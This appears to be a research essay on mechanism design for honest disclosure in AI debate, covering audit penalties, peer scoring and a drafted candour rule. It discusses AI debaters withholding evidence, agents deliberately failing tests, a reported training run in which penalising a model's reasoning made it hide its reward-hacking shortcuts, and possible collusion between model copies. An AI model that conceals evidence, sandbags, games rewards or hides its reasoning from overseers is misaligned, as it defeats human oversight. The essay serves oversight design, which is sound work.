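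Accusing a debater of withholding evidence is an especially tempting bluff, because an honest debater may be unable to prove that it has nothing more. Suppose an opponent is about to lose but would win if the debater were found to be withholding. Audits miss half of all omissions and wrongly convict an honest debater 5% of the time, so if failed accusations carry no penalty, the opponent should always accuse. If the designer set the penalty at a quarter of a win, the opponent would gain by accusing only if it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the debater was withholding. A penalty of more than one win would deter even an opponent that was certain of the withholding, because the audit might miss it.

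A simpler rule is to choose audits at random and give the opponent no share of the penalty. The opponent still benefits from showing the judge real evidence but gains nothing from a bare accusation.

### Agents that can conceal but not counterfeit

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use economic theory to study how a designer should reward AI agents whose abilities and aims are unknown. Their main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but not fake one, so a model can fail a hard test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its ability. The idea comes from Green and Laffont (1986), and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) also applies it to sources of information. Likewise, a debater with an authentic log can hide a run but can't turn a failure into a pass.

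In one example, the designer tests an agent and then sets a limit on what it may do. Each agent has an ability between 0 and 1 and a bias that makes it go too far. If the designer knew both, the best limit would be the agent's ability or 1 minus its bias, whichever is lower. An agent with ability 0.6 and bias 0.1 would get a limit of 0.6, while one with ability 1 and bias 0.5 would get 0.5, so the second agent would do better by pretending to be the first. Agents report honestly only if showing more ability never brings a tighter limit. When bias always rises with ability, testing is useless and the designer can do no better than set one limit for everyone. When bias falls with ability, the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias.

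In a debate, adverse evidence lowers the judge's confidence in the debater's case, so a debater that discloses more of it gets a worse result. A reward based only on the verdict can't remove this penalty unless the verdict stops affecting the reward. The designer has to either add a candour score large enough to outweigh the loss or have a program send the log, so that the debater can't withhold it.

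Competing agents can help, because what one knows may be evidence about what the other knows. In another example, two agents both receive a "high" signal half the time. Otherwise, one receives "high" and the other "low". An agent with a low signal knows that the other's is high, while an agent with a high signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's is high too. The designer converts each agent's report into the forecast that an honest agent would make about the other's report, and scores that forecast. Honesty earns an agent 2/9 of a point more on average than lying, whichever signal it received. To outweigh a gain of 20 percentage points in the chance of winning, each point would have to be worth more than 0.9 of a win.

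Bergemann and colleagues point out that, with AI agents, the designer can make such rewards as large as necessary without giving anything up. In theory, even a slight difference in what the agents expect of each other is enough for the method to work. But if one type of agent expected a "high" report with probability 51% and the other with probability 50%, the multiplier would have to be about 1,000 wins, and small errors in the designer's assumptions would matter a great deal. The method cannot work if the opponent knows nothing related to the private log.

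Scoring agents against one another has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who used it to recover most of the accuracy that language models had lost when trained to deceive. However, the theory shows only that honesty is one possible equilibrium. Two copies of the same model might both learn to report that nothing is missing, and Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

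They also show that penalising disagreement is not enough, because two biased agents can avoid the penalty by agreeing on the same wrong action. Their solution is to work out each agent's bias from the size of the disagreement, then adjust the rewards to cancel it. This brings both agents as close to the right action as the designer likes, but only if the designer knows exactly how the two biases are related. So in AI debate, two debaters' agreement that the record is complete does not prove that it is.

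### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, a kind of reward hacking, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the changes during training. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

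This was a small run that did not produce a released model. Google also did a similar run in which the scoring had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related effect from penalising a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, a penalty unrelated to honesty. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but wrote its reasoning as if it were solving the problem properly. Cundy and Gleave found that a similar penalty made models more honest, but their penalty was for drifting from an honest version of the model, and they judged the answers, not the reasoning.

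A candour penalty must apply to hiding evidence, never to what a debater discloses. If a debater admits that it cancelled a test because it expected a failure, the judge may hold the missing test against it, but its candour score should not drop. Otherwise the next debater who expects a failure will cancel the test and say nothing.

A debater that realizes during the debate that it forgot to disclose a failure should also be able to report it without penalty. But this amnesty has to end before the designer chooses which debates to audit. Otherwise, a debater could hide everything, wait to see whether its debate was in the audited 10%, and confess only if it was.

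### How to word the rule

If a rule covers only decisive evidence, the debater must judge the importance of evidence against itself and may gamble on leaving some out. A rule that covers anything unfavourable avoids this problem but makes honest mistakes more likely. If an honest debater has 100 slightly unfavourable documents and a 1% chance of overlooking each, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one. The rule should therefore require debaters to disclose anything unfavourable and use importance only to set the penalty. There is no reason to allow any omissions of test results, since a program can count them. An audit of documents should allow for the share that an honest reader would miss.

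The opponent should receive the full record, and the judge should receive a short list of failures. The opponent has a motive to search a long log and usually has the time. But the opponent may not recognise what matters in the log if it is no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the weak point *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identified. The judge therefore needs its own list.

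The best time to collect evidence from the debaters is before the designer assigns sides. At that point a failed test could turn out to help or hurt a debater's case, so the debater has little reason to hide it. The designer can't collect evidence this early when debaters choose their own answers, or for tests they run later, so the debate needs a second deadline before the opening statements. The opponent must have enough time after that deadline to read the evidence.

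A rule based on these choices could read:

Before sides are assigned, each debater must give the other every test result and document that it, its copies or its helpers have obtained, including cancelled tests. Before opening statements, each must use the standard form to give the judge the total number of tests and a list of everything it knows that would lower confidence in its side, however unimportant it thinks the information is. This list does not count towards the word limit. A debater that learns of anything else before the verdict must add it at once, and loses no candour points for a correction made by then. After the verdict, some debates are audited at random. If a debater left something out, the debate is judged again and the debater loses candour points according to how much the omission changed its chance of winning, with a fixed minimum. Its opponent does not receive those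 points. Nothing a debater discloses reduces its candour score.

The designer would exempt strategy notes from the first clause. The second clause needs a definition of "everything you know" that an auditor can apply, such as whatever is in the debater's files and saved context, plus the answers a copy of the debater would give to a published list of questions.
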